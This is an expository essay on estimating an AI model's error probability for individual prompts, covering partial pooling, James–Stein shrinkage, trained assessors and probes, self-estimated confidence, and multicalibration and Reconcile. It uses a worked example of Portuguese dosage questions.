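Longjohn and colleagues give an example meant to show the benefit of a prior. Two models, A and B, answer three sets of questions. Both have a true accuracy of 50% on each set, except that B's is 52.5% on the first. That set has 200 questions, of which A gets 100 right and B 115. The other sets have 10,000 and 20,000 questions, and each model gets exactly half of the questions in each set right. Repeatedly resampling the answers gives a 95% interval that includes zero for the difference in average accuracy. A hierarchical model with a prior worth 4,000 questions gives B a lead of between 0.3 and 2.1 points, which correctly identifies B as better.

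However, nearly all of the evidence that B is better in this example came from the prior, which put A's accuracy at 50% and B's at 52.5% before either had answered anything. With a prior of 50% for both, the partial pooling formula would give B an average lead of only about 0.1 points, and the interval would include zero.

A prior that looks neutral can also strongly affect the estimate for a small cell. In their application to 16 image models on 19 tasks, with answers simulated to match published accuracies, Longjohn and colleagues gave each of the two numbers in the beta curve an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, to allow for a wide range of values. Under this prior, the chance that *m* is 20 or less is about one in 500,000. The prior did little harm there. Each task had at least 711 test images, and the top model's average accuracy was 68.0% with or without the hierarchical model.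 In a benchmark with only a few cells of ten prompts each, the same prior would replace the cells' frequencies almost entirely with the group's.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend hierarchical models even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. They acknowledge that priors involve choices, but reply that analysts state these choices openly, so others can criticise them. This is fair, and choosing a reference class without comment is worse. But their main worked example has plenty of data, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling hardly changes the estimated accuracies, which are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

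A hierarchical model does change the overall figure. If every question counts equally, accuracy is about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model gives about 66%, midway between the figures for coding and reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates overall performance, but whether it does depends on what someone wants to predict. For a new question drawn from the same mixture, 78% is right. The lower figure suits someone who is equally likely to ask about coding or reasoning, and neither figure suits a user who knows that her question is about coding.

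### Shrinkage and total error

The best argument for pooling doesn't depend on a prior at all. In the 1950s, Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates several averages at once, using each group's own average isn't the best policy. With Willard James, he later gave a formula that does better. In the version that pools towards the overall average $\bar z$, the estimate for group *i* of *N* is

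$$\hat\mu_i = \bar z + \left(1-\frac{(N-3)\sigma^2}{S}\right)(z_i-\bar z), \qquad S=\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the group's own average and $\sigma^2$ is its sampling variance. If there are at least four groups, with normally distributed errors of equal size, the expected total of the squared errors is lower than with the separate averages. This holds *whatever the true values are*. The data also set the amount of pooling, since groups that differ widely make *S* large and leave each estimate near its own average.

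A famous example uses 18 baseball players' batting averages, the share of their attempts that were hits. Each player had made 45 attempts early in the 1970 season, and the aim was to predict his average over the rest of it. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, pooling cut the total squared error to 28% of what the players' own early averages would have given, and moved 16 of the 18 predictions closer to the actual averages.

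Stein's result is about the total error, though, and individual estimates can get worse. Efron's chapter reports a simulation with ten groups, one with a true value far from the rest. Pooling reduced the average squared error for the nine ordinary groups but nearly doubled it for the unusual one, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total still fell, from 10.12 to 8.13. If the dosage question falls in the unusual cell, the user who asked it gains nothing from better estimates for the other nine.

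Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) treats the same numbers as cure rates for 18 experimental drugs. Pooling lowered the early average of the best player, Roberto Clemente, from 0.400 to 0.294. Few people would mind that for a batting average, but a patient might object if the most promising drug's cure rate were lowered because of the other 17. Efron thinks large analyses can't do without such indirect evidence, but he calls it "a dangerous sword to wield" and asks for a theory of how relevant a group's data are to an individual estimate.

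One compromise limits how far pooling can move an estimate. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's figure would fall only to 0.334, and the predictions for all the players together would lose about 10% of the benefit of pooling. For the ten Portuguese dosage questions, one standard error is about 12.6 points, so the 39% estimate would fall to 33%. The company would still review the reply if it used that estimate, but not if it used the one from dosage questions.

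Stein's theorem isn't a basis for choosing between the groupings, because it doesn't require the groups to have anything in common. Pooling across languages lowers the expected total error over the dosage cells, and pooling across topics lowers it over the Portuguese cells. Both guarantees hold, at least approximately, and both totals include the Portuguese dosage cell, which is the one the user cares about.

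### Testing a grouping on held-out data

Testers can check which grouping predicts best, which was rarely done with the reference classes that earlier philosophers discussed. They could hide half of the prompts in every cell, estimate each cell's rate from the other half with each method of pooling, and compare the estimates with the hidden results. If adding the effects of topic and language predicted those results much better than using topic alone, testers would have good reason to take the 39% more seriously than the 20%.

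Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, develop a check of this kind. Their methods come from *small area estimation*, which survey statisticians use when a large survey has only a few respondents in some districts. If $z_i$ is the direct estimate for group *i*, $d_i$ its sampling variance and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true rates around a regression line, the pooled estimate is

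$$\gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad \gamma_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

The term $x_i^{\top}\beta$ is the line's prediction from the group's known features. The weight $\gamma_i$ has the same role as *n*/(*n* + *m*) in the beta-binomial formula.

They tested this on 9,324 questions of 34 types, all of which the language model phi-4 had already answered. They repeatedly sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with phi-4's true accuracy on each type. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 points. Pulling the estimates for all the types towards a common average barely reduced it. Adding extra information, such as the share of earlier language models that had answered each question correctly, and accounting for the grouping of question types into five benchmarks reduced the typical error to 5.9 points. Most of the improvement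 came from the extra information.

The best grouping also varied. Their other dataset has 68,371 ratings of replies, divided into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation. These features are crossed, but Kawano and colleagues nested the types of conversation within each language model. When the only extra information was a language model's predictions of users' ratings, the nested version had a typical error of 1.94 points on a scale of 1 to 100, against 2.25 for pooling all the groups. When they added details of the conversations, such as the length of the reply, the nested version did worse than pooling, with an error of 1.72 points against 1.53. In their worked example, a score calculated from a single sample put all seven candidate methods in the correct order.

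Hardy and colleagues also tested their hierarchical model by comparing its rankings with results on four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for rankings based on plain average scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven language models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the hierarchical model did better in all four.

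These results support pooling for anyone who needs many estimates at once. They are less decisive for a single cell, because a test on held-out data also produces an average over cells. A model that adds the effects of topic and language might predict best over all 200 cells, while one that pools by topic might predict best over the cells where numbers matter. The target cell belongs to both sets, so the testers would have to decide which set to use for the comparison.

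*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses other groups' data in a more limited way. Its method is for cases where an automatic marker has scored every reply and people have marked only a few. The other groups' data are used only to adjust the automatic scores, for example by lowering them if the marker is too lenient. The target group's human marks then correct for any remaining bias. If the groups are unlike each other, the estimate is less precise, but its interval is still valid with enough human marks.

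For the dosage example, a second language model could mark the answers to hundreds of new Portuguese dosage questions. Its scores could be adjusted using human experts' marks on other topics, and a pharmacist would mark a random sample of the new answers to correct the result. This avoids assuming that Portuguese dosage questions fail about as often as some other group. But if the pharmacist marks only ten answers, the correction will be about as uncertain as the original cell's estimate, unless the second model is already good at spotting wrong doses.

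## Can a trained predictor give each prompt its own probability?

Testers can train a second program to read a prompt and return the probability that the model will get it wrong, instead of choosing a group for the dosage question by hand. The training data are prompts that the model has already answered. Each prompt *x* is represented as a list of numbers, its features, and has a label *y*, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Training adjusts the predictor until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible, and the testers then check it on prompts they held back. The predictor can then give the dosage question its own probability, perhaps 23.7%.

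There is still a class, though. Many common predictors calculate their output as a weighted sum of the training marks:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i .$$

An ordinary frequency is the special case of a weighted average in which each of the *n* prompts in the reference class has a weight of 1/*n* and every other prompt has a weight of zero. A nearest-neighbour predictor gives equal weight to, say, the 50 training prompts most similar to the new one. A random forest uses hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the new prompt's features to place it in a small group of training prompts, then returns the frequency in that group. The forest averages these frequencies, and so averages over hundreds of reference classes that all contain the new prompt.

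Which prompts count as similar depends on the features. A common choice is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so related texts get similar lists. If the embedding mostly reflects subject matter, the dosage question's 50 neighbours will be dosage questions in many languages, and the output will be near 20%. If it mostly reflects language, they will be Portuguese prompts on many subjects, and the output will be nearer 30%. Neural networks don't follow such a simple formula, but Roth and Tolbert hold that training any statistical model "ultimately amounts to finding such groupings automatically", and so doesn't avoid the problem.

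### Ranking prompts and giving correct probabilities

A predictor can be good at one of two things and bad at the other. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank failures above successes. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted error rate than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the prompts given a 20% chance of error do go wrong. Testers often measure it by sorting the predictions into bins and averaging the gaps:

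$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr| .$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. $n_b$ is the number of prompts in bin *b*, $\bar p_b$ is their average prediction, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that went wrong.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, although its probabilities are badly wrong.

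The difference costs the company money. Suppose the model answers ten new dosage questions and gets two wrong. As before, a review costs €5, a missed error costs €20, and the company reviews any reply whose probability of error is above 25%.

| Predictor | Probability given to the two errors | Probability given to the eight correct answers | AUROC | Replies reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
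| Ranks well, probabilities too high | 40% | 30% | 1 | 10 | €50 |
| Same frequency for every prompt | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | €40 |
| Right in both respects | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 | €10 |

The predictor with the perfect ranking is the most expensive because all its probabilities are above the threshold. Testers could correct this by *recalibration*, which means marking a sample of replies and fitting a formula that shifts the probabilities but keeps their order. To do this, they would have to decide which prompts to sample.

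### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Predictors of this kind are often called assessors. Training an assessor for one language model normally requires that model's results on thousands of prompts. To avoid collecting these for every new model, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a single assessor on the results of many older models, and described each model by its successes and failures on about 100 reference prompts. Testers then only have to run a new model on those 100 prompts to use the assessor. On prompts from the same mixture as the training data, this worked nearly as well as an assessor built for the new model alone, and 100 prompts picked at random did about as well as a carefully selected set. When the test prompts came from kinds of task missing from the training data, such as arithmetic, all the assessors generally got worse and some were close to guessing.

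Better features help with this. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* the following year, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) described each prompt by what answering it requires. They wrote 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate 16,108 prompts on each from 0 to "5+". A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess. They trained a random forest to predict each of 15 language models' successes from these ratings, and compared it with two predictors that used the prompts' text directly. One used averaged word embeddings, and the other was a language model they had trained further for this task.

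| Features used | New prompts from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | AUROC 0.84, ECE 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |
| Text, read by a trained language model | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |

These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models, none of which is recent as of 2026. A predictor that always gave the model's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the rated demands carry information about individual prompts even on unfamiliar benchmarks. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on those benchmarks, presumably because words associated with failure in one benchmark were associated with success in another.

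The ratings also define a reference class. None of the 19 scales covers the prompt's language. A dosage question and its Portuguese translation would probably get almost the same ratings, so the forest would give both a probability close to the 20% for dosage questions. That could be a good estimate, but only if language makes little difference to how often the model fails.

### The same score in another language

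A model's success rate can depend heavily on the language of the prompt. For *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 3,000 English mathematics problems into nine other languages, not including Portuguese. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the test problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili.

Paganelli and colleagues use *probes*, simple formulas that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) had found that these numbers contain an estimate of the model's chance of success, and that this model-specific difficulty differs systematically from what people find hard. Paganelli and colleagues ran every problem five times in each language and trained the probes on the share of correct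 runs, so the target was a success rate for each prompt.

For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained only on English still ranked problems fairly well in the other nine languages. Its average AUROC was 0.729, against 0.758 for probes trained on the language in question. But its ECE was 0.125, against 0.031, so its probabilities were off by more than 12 percentage points on average. The same score corresponded to different observed frequencies in different languages, and recalibrating with one formula for all the languages lowered the ECE only to 0.099. A probe trained on the same number of problems, spread evenly over the ten languages, was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.043.

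The error also mattered when they used the probabilities to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each problem. With the English probes, 80.8% of the answers were correct, compared with 85.9% when the strongest configuration answered every problem. Recalibration raised the 80.8% to 85.0%, and the multilingual probes reached 86.6% at 13% lower estimated cost.

So testers who trained a probe on an English medical benchmark could probably trust its ranking of Portuguese dosage questions more than its percentages, but the company's rule depends on the percentages. Even the multilingual probe's average error of 4.3 points is nearly as large as the 5-point gap between 20% and the 25% threshold.

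### Learning from votes

Users' votes are another source of training data, and are far more plentiful than expert marks. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of thin strata. For example, only 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) ask for SQL database queries. A stable ranking for SQL alone takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so it would require around a million votes in all, and a narrower category would need still more.

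They trained a language model to read a prompt *z* and output a coefficient $\theta_m(z)$ for every competing model *m*. The predicted probability that voters prefer model *B*'s reply to model *A*'s is

$$\Pr(B \text{ beats } A \mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_B(z)-\theta_A(z))}} .$$

If *B*'s coefficient is higher by 1, it should win 73% of the votes on that prompt. Frick and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. On 41,507 votes kept for testing, its predictions were much better than those from the ordinary leaderboard, which uses the same coefficients for every prompt. In January 2025, they also entered a system on the site that sent each prompt to the model with the highest coefficient for it. The system took first place with a score of 1389, 25 points above the best single model.

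The drawback for the woman with the dosage question is that the formula uses only the differences between models' coefficients. Adding 3 to every coefficient changes no prediction, so the coefficients are no guide to whether all the models answer a prompt correctly or all get it wrong. Another version of the method also learns from votes that both replies were bad. This sets an absolute level, but it measures voters' approval rather than correctness, and voters often prefer a wrong answer. The rankings carry over to correctness to some extent, since the largest version of the system beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers.

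### Retrieving similar tasks

Someone who writes a short computer program usually tries it on a few cases and then trusts it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, explain why this works less well for language models. For each of 70 tasks, such as recognising valid phone numbers, they had a language model write ten ordinary programs and ten prompts, then ran each one on about 100 cases. The ordinary programs tended to pass all the cases or none. The prompts' success rates were spread out, and many were nearly perfect.

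Passing a few tests is therefore better evidence of reliability for an ordinary program than for a prompt. Suppose that 49% of ordinary programs are always right, 49% are always wrong and 2% are right half the time. By Bayes' rule, a program that has passed three tests has about a 0.25% chance of failing the next. Now suppose that a third of prompts succeed every time, a third succeed 80% of the time and a third succeed 50% of the time. A prompt that has passed three tests then has about a 10% chance of failing the next.

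The answer depends heavily on the prior distribution. Zheng and colleagues propose RAP, a method that builds this prior by retrieval. It first finds the tasks in an existing collection whose text is most similar to the few examples at hand. It then finds other prompts that succeeded and failed on the same retrieved tasks as the prompt under test. Each of these supplies a beta curve, to which RAP adds the observed successes and failures, as in the beta-binomial model. The retrieved evidence can count for at most 40 examples. RAP gave better predictions than either ignoring the collection or using all of it.

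This is partial pooling with the group chosen by text similarity. The answer to Efron's question "Which others?" is automatic and depends on how the embedding measures similarity. For Portuguese dosage questions, the others could be dosage questions in Spanish or Portuguese questions about vitamins. The result is also a success rate for a whole task, not for one case of it.

### Asking the model itself

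The easiest predictor to obtain is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. This overconfidence shrank from one model to the next in the Claude family, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Most models' estimates still separated the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasons could work out the whole solution before giving its estimate. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since had several successors.

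Experiencing failure helped only some of the models. In another experiment, a model could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

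Subtracting 20 points from a model's stated confidence corrects it only if the model is overconfident by 20 points on Python tasks and dosage questions alike. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that results carry over even between closely related tasks. Ren and colleagues had language models predict one column of a table from the others, such as a person's answer to one survey question from the rest, for 316 such tasks in 31 tables. Only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o-mini did was between tables, and the rest was between tasks within the same table. The share between tables rose to 53% after they allowed for some tasks being harder to predict. They conclude that anyone relying on a model for a task has to validate it on that task, not on the general subject. The models' ratings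 of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide.

Predicting survey answers is quite different from answering medical questions, so the 19% may not transfer. Still, a clinic shouldn't assume that a correction worked out on questions about side effects will also be right for questions about dosages.

### Do neural networks escape the problem?

Roth and Tolbert mention an argument by Buchholz (2023) that neural networks can, in certain cases, avoid the reference class problem because they learn from very many features without overfitting. Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training data so closely that predictions for new cases get worse.

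Twelve yes-or-no features produce 4,096 cells, and a table of frequencies needs several prompts in each. A network can do without them because it can learn about decimal commas from German engineering questions, about medicines from English questions and about Portuguese from history questions, then combine these for a cell that has no prompts. If a network can use every detail of the target prompt and remain reliable, it seems to avoid the trade-off between narrow classes and steady frequencies. The results on left-out benchmarks give this some support, since the predictors based on rated demands kept much of their accuracy on prompts unlike those in training.

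Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often disagree about the same individual, citing Marx and colleagues (2020) and Black and colleagues (2022). They consider this disagreement strong evidence against Buchholz, because good networks should converge on a case's probability if the details of the case determined it.

Even predictors that aren't networks can easily disagree in this way. One predictor uses only topic and gives 20% to dosage questions. Another uses only language and gives 30% to Portuguese prompts. Each gives 8.9% to the rest, and both are perfectly calibrated on the benchmark. Their average squared errors are 0.0889 and 0.0879, and the gap is smaller than its standard error, so the testers can't tell which predictor is more accurate. Yet their probabilities differ by at least ten percentage points on 290 of the 2,000 prompts.

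Zhou and colleagues' forest and trained language model may have given different probabilities for the same prompt. Both had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, but on left-out benchmarks the forest averaged 0.75 and the language model 0.69, so they had evidently learned different things. These averages don't show how often the two disagreed on individual prompts.

Buchholz's defenders could answer that each simple predictor ignores a useful feature, and that a network would use both features. That is true, and using both would remove most of the disagreement. On the 90 Portuguese prompts about other topics, the model failed 31% of the time, so the topic predictor's 8.9% is plainly wrong there. On the 190 dosage questions in other languages, it failed 20% of the time, so the language predictor's 8.9% is wrong there too. When predictors disagree over that many prompts, testers can correct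 at least one of them.

Two networks could give the same probabilities for the other 1,990 prompts and still differ on the ten dosage questions in Portuguese, because one has learned to add the effects of topic and language and the other hasn't. If the first gave these ten prompts 50% and the second gave them 20%, the second would have the lower average squared error over the whole benchmark, but only by 0.00045. No test of overall accuracy would detect that difference, yet it would determine whether a reply went to the pharmacist, as it would under the first network, or straight to the user.

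## What if a predictor is right on many overlapping classes at once?

The predictor that uses only a prompt's topic gives every dosage question a 20% chance of error and every other prompt 8.9%. Its average is right for the dosage questions. For the 100 Portuguese prompts, its average is 10%, but the model answered 30% of them incorrectly. This predictor is faulty whichever class is the right one for the target prompt. Its average ought to match the observed frequency on both classes, and on any other class that matters to the people who use it.

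Roth and Tolbert turn this idea into a definition. Let *f*(*e*) be the probability of error that the predictor gives to prompt *e*, and let *F*(*e*) be 1 if the model gets that prompt wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor is *ε-consistent* with a class *S* if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(e)\mid e\in S]-\mathbb{E}[F(e)\mid e\in S]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon ,$$

which means that its average prediction for the class is within ε of the frequency of errors there. It is *ε-multicalibrated* for a collection of classes if it is ε-consistent with every class in the collection, however much the classes overlap. In direct inference, the 20% and the 30% were rival answers for one prompt. Here they are two conditions that a single set of predictions has to meet.

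### Correcting one class at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 and showed how to achieve it. Testers look for a class in the collection on which the predictor's average is off by more than ε. They add the difference to every prediction in that class and repeat the process until no such class is left.

Suppose the testers start with the topic predictor, a tolerance of 5 points and three classes: all prompts, dosage questions and Portuguese prompts. The predictor fails only on the Portuguese prompts, so they add 20 points to the prediction for each of those 100 prompts. Because the classes overlap, this also raises the average prediction for dosage questions to 21% and the average for the whole benchmark to 11%. Both are still within the tolerance, so the process ends. With a tolerance close to zero, the testers would keep making smaller and smaller corrections,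 and the predictions would settle at the values in the last column.

| Prompts | Topic predictor | After one correction | After many small corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage questions in Portuguese | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Other dosage questions | 20% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Other Portuguese prompts | 8.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| All the rest | 8.9% | 8.9% | 7.8% |

The cell is not in the collection, so the predictor assigns 40% to its ten prompts, although the model got only two of them wrong. The testers could add the cell, but then they would be correcting the predictor on the evidence of ten prompts.

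Each correction makes the predictor more accurate overall. Let Δ be the observed frequency in the class minus the average prediction there. After the testers add Δ to every prediction in the class, the average squared error within it is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f+\Delta-F)^2\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[(f-F)^2\mid S]+2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f-F\mid S]+\Delta^2=\mathbb{E}[(f-F)^2\mid S]-\Delta^2 ,$$

because the average of *f* − *F* in the class is −Δ. If the class makes up a share μ of all prompts, the squared error over all prompts falls by μΔ². In the example, μ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.2, so the error falls by 0.002, from 0.0889 to 0.0869. (If a correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit lowers the error further.)

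The process must stop because squared error can't fall below zero. The testers correct a class only when Δ is larger than ε, so each correction lowers the squared error by at least με². With a tolerance ε of 5 points and no class smaller than 5% of the benchmark (μ = 0.05), that is at least 0.000125. The squared error starts at 0.0889, so the testers can make at most 711 corrections.

The testers estimate the frequencies from a sample, so they also need enough data. According to Roth and Tolbert, the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but much faster as the rarest class gets rarer. The testers can therefore check thousands of common classes, but may not have enough data to check a single very rare one.

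A predictor can be right on average for a class and still make bad predictions within it. Suppose a model gets 20% of dosage questions wrong, whether or not they name a brand, and half of them do. A predictor that gives 40% to the questions that name a brand and 0% to the rest has exactly the right average for dosage questions, but it is wrong about both groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "multicalibration" for a stricter condition, which requires predictions to be right at each score within each class. For example, about 40% of the dosage questions given 40% should go wrong. Roth and Tolbert's definition can include this condition because it allows classes that depend on the predictor's own output, such as "dosage questions given 40%".

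### The problem at scale

Roth and Tolbert distinguish between two reference class problems. The *individual* problem concerns one case for which different classes support different probabilities, and they accept that statistics can't solve it. The *problem at scale* arises when two predictors are both ε-consistent with every class in the collection, yet their predictions differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. Roth and Tolbert argue that data can solve this second problem, even though a predictor makes thousands of individual predictions and each could be arbitrary.

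They take the prompts on which the two predictors differ by more than ε and split them by which predictor gives the higher probability. If these prompts make up at least a share ε of the total, one of the two groups must make up at least ε/2 of the total. In that group, the same predictor is higher by more than ε on every prompt, so their average probabilities also differ by more than ε, and the observed frequency can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one predictor is therefore wrong about this group, and the testers can correct it there.

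The disagreement itself has supplied a reference class that nobody had to think of beforehand. The testers repeat the step until the predictors differ by more than ε on no more than a share ε of prompts. Each correction lowers one predictor's squared error by at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{8},$$

so this process must stop too. Its inventors call it *Reconcile*.

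The procedure works quickly on the topic predictor and the language predictor, which gives 30% to Portuguese prompts and 8.9% to the rest. The topic predictor is higher on the 190 dosage questions in other languages, where the observed rate is 20%, so the language predictor's 8.9% is too low. The language predictor is higher on the 100 Portuguese prompts, where the observed rate is 30%, so the topic predictor's average of 10% is too low. After one correction to each, they differ by more than 5 points only on the ten dosage questions in Portuguese, where the topic predictor gives 40% and the language predictor gives 30%.

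Roth and Tolbert give an idea of the cost in general. If both predictors start with a squared error *E* of at most 0.1, and ε is 0.05, the number of rounds scales as

$$\frac{E}{\varepsilon^3}=800 .$$

If the testers accept a probability δ of 0.05 that the guarantee fails, the number of marked cases they need scales as

$$\frac{\sqrt{E}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{3.5}}\approx 34{,}000 .$$

These counts are rough, because Roth and Tolbert's notation leaves out constant factors. If we keep the 8 in ε³/8 and add the two predictors' starting errors, the guaranteed limit rises to 12,800 rounds, which is still little work for a computer. The 34,000 figure also depends on a technique for safely reusing data between rounds. With fresh data in every round, it would be about 960,000.

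The requirement doesn't grow with the number of features or the complexity of the predictors. A company with millions of marked replies could easily meet it, but a benchmark of 2,000 prompts is far too small.

This is consistent with the evidence that equally accurate networks often disagree. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, which introduced the Reconcile procedure, explains that ordinary training looks for the best predictor of a fixed type, such as a network with a particular design. Several predictors of that type can be equally good, but Reconcile can produce a predictor of another type that is better than any of them.

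The procedure guarantees that predictors will agree, but they can still all be wrong. For example, two predictors might both give every prompt a 10% chance of failure when a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. If someone then offers a third predictor with a lower squared error, the first two have to be revised or replaced. The paper calls individual probabilities "contestable" because a critic who thinks a predictor is wrong can propose another one, and if the two disagree enough, data will refute at least one of them.

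### Ten prompts that stay in dispute

The dosage example shows what "enough" leaves out. Here are two more predictors for the same benchmark.

| Prompts | Number | First predictor | Second predictor | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage questions in Portuguese | 10 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Other dosage questions | 190 | 20.5% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| Other Portuguese prompts | 90 | 32.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
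| All the rest | 1,710 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 7.7% |

Both predictors average 10% over the whole benchmark, 20% over the dosage questions and 30% over the Portuguese prompts. These averages match all three observed frequencies, so the correction algorithm changes neither predictor. But the first predictor gives the target prompt a 10% chance of error, which would send the reply straight to the user, while the second gives it a 50% chance, which would send the reply to the pharmacist.

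The two predictors differ by more than 5 points only on the ten prompts in the cell, which are 0.5% of the benchmark. With ε at 0.05, Reconcile makes a change only when they differ by that much on at least 5% of prompts, so it leaves both as they are. The two errors in the cell are about four times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 50%, which favours the first predictor, but ten prompts are too few to decide between them.

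The stricter definition doesn't help much either. The second predictor gives 50% only to prompts in the cell, so the class of prompts given 50% is the cell itself, and the prediction there is 30 points too high. But the usual measures weight each gap by the share of prompts it affects, so the second predictor's squared gaps average only about 0.0005 over the benchmark, well within the tolerance testers would normally set.

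The testers could choose a smaller ε. At 0.02, the predictors are in conflict. Each has to compensate elsewhere for its number in the cell, so they now count as disagreeing on all 290 prompts that are dosage questions, in Portuguese, or both. On the 280 of these outside the cell, their averages are 24.3% and 21.4%, and the observed frequency is 23.6%. The second predictor looks worse, but the standard error is about 2.5 points, so this could be luck. By the formula above, the testers would need about 840,000 marked prompts. Even then, the correction would raise the second predictor's numbers on prompts like those 280 and leave its 50% for the cell unchanged.

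Ruling out a large disagreement on 0.5% of prompts requires an ε below 0.005, and by the same formula that would take more than 100 million prompts. Writing twenty new dosage questions in Portuguese would be far easier, and the results would nearly always distinguish the two predictors.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* illustrates this kind of leftover case with Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still disagree. He has little reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. The paper's answer is that an institution can treat people like Kasey specially because there are few of them, for example by asking a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is better for him.

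That is good advice for the company. Of 10,000 prompts in the same mixture as the benchmark, about 50 would be dosage questions in Portuguese, and reviewing them all would cost €250. Sending the replies out unreviewed would cost about €100 if the first predictor is right and €500 if the second is, so review would waste €150 in one case and save €250 in the other. But the company can take this precaution only if it runs both predictors and compares them on every prompt, because the first predictor's 10% doesn't show that an equally well-supported predictor would have given 50%.

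### Confidence scores for language models

Developers who apply multicalibration to language models usually predict whether an answer is right, and each class is a group of answers with something in common. Detommaso and colleagues first got a rough score by asking a model whether an answer was true or false and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two words. They then formed overlapping groups, either by clustering the embeddings of the prompts or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a prompt was about mathematics.

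Their results, for small, old models, are better for some subjects than for answers as a whole. On MMLU, correcting the scores for groups found by clustering lowered the average squared error from 0.305 to 0.225, but fitting one formula to all the scores, without groups, lowered it to 0.228. For questions on medicine, the uncorrected scores were typically about 25 points from the observed frequencies. *Histogram binning*, a standard method that replaces each score with the observed frequency among answers with similar scores, left a gap of about 23 points. Multicalibration with groups from the yes-or-no questions reduced the gap to about 8 points, and the single formula did almost as well.

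Detommaso and colleagues also found that the basic correction algorithm could make predictions worse. Its squared error on MMLU was 0.252, higher than with histogram binning, because it fitted chance results in very small groups. Their improved version corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the error on held-back data no longer falls or the next set to correct is too small. These precautions are sensible, but an algorithm that skips small sets will probably skip the ten dosage questions in Portuguese.

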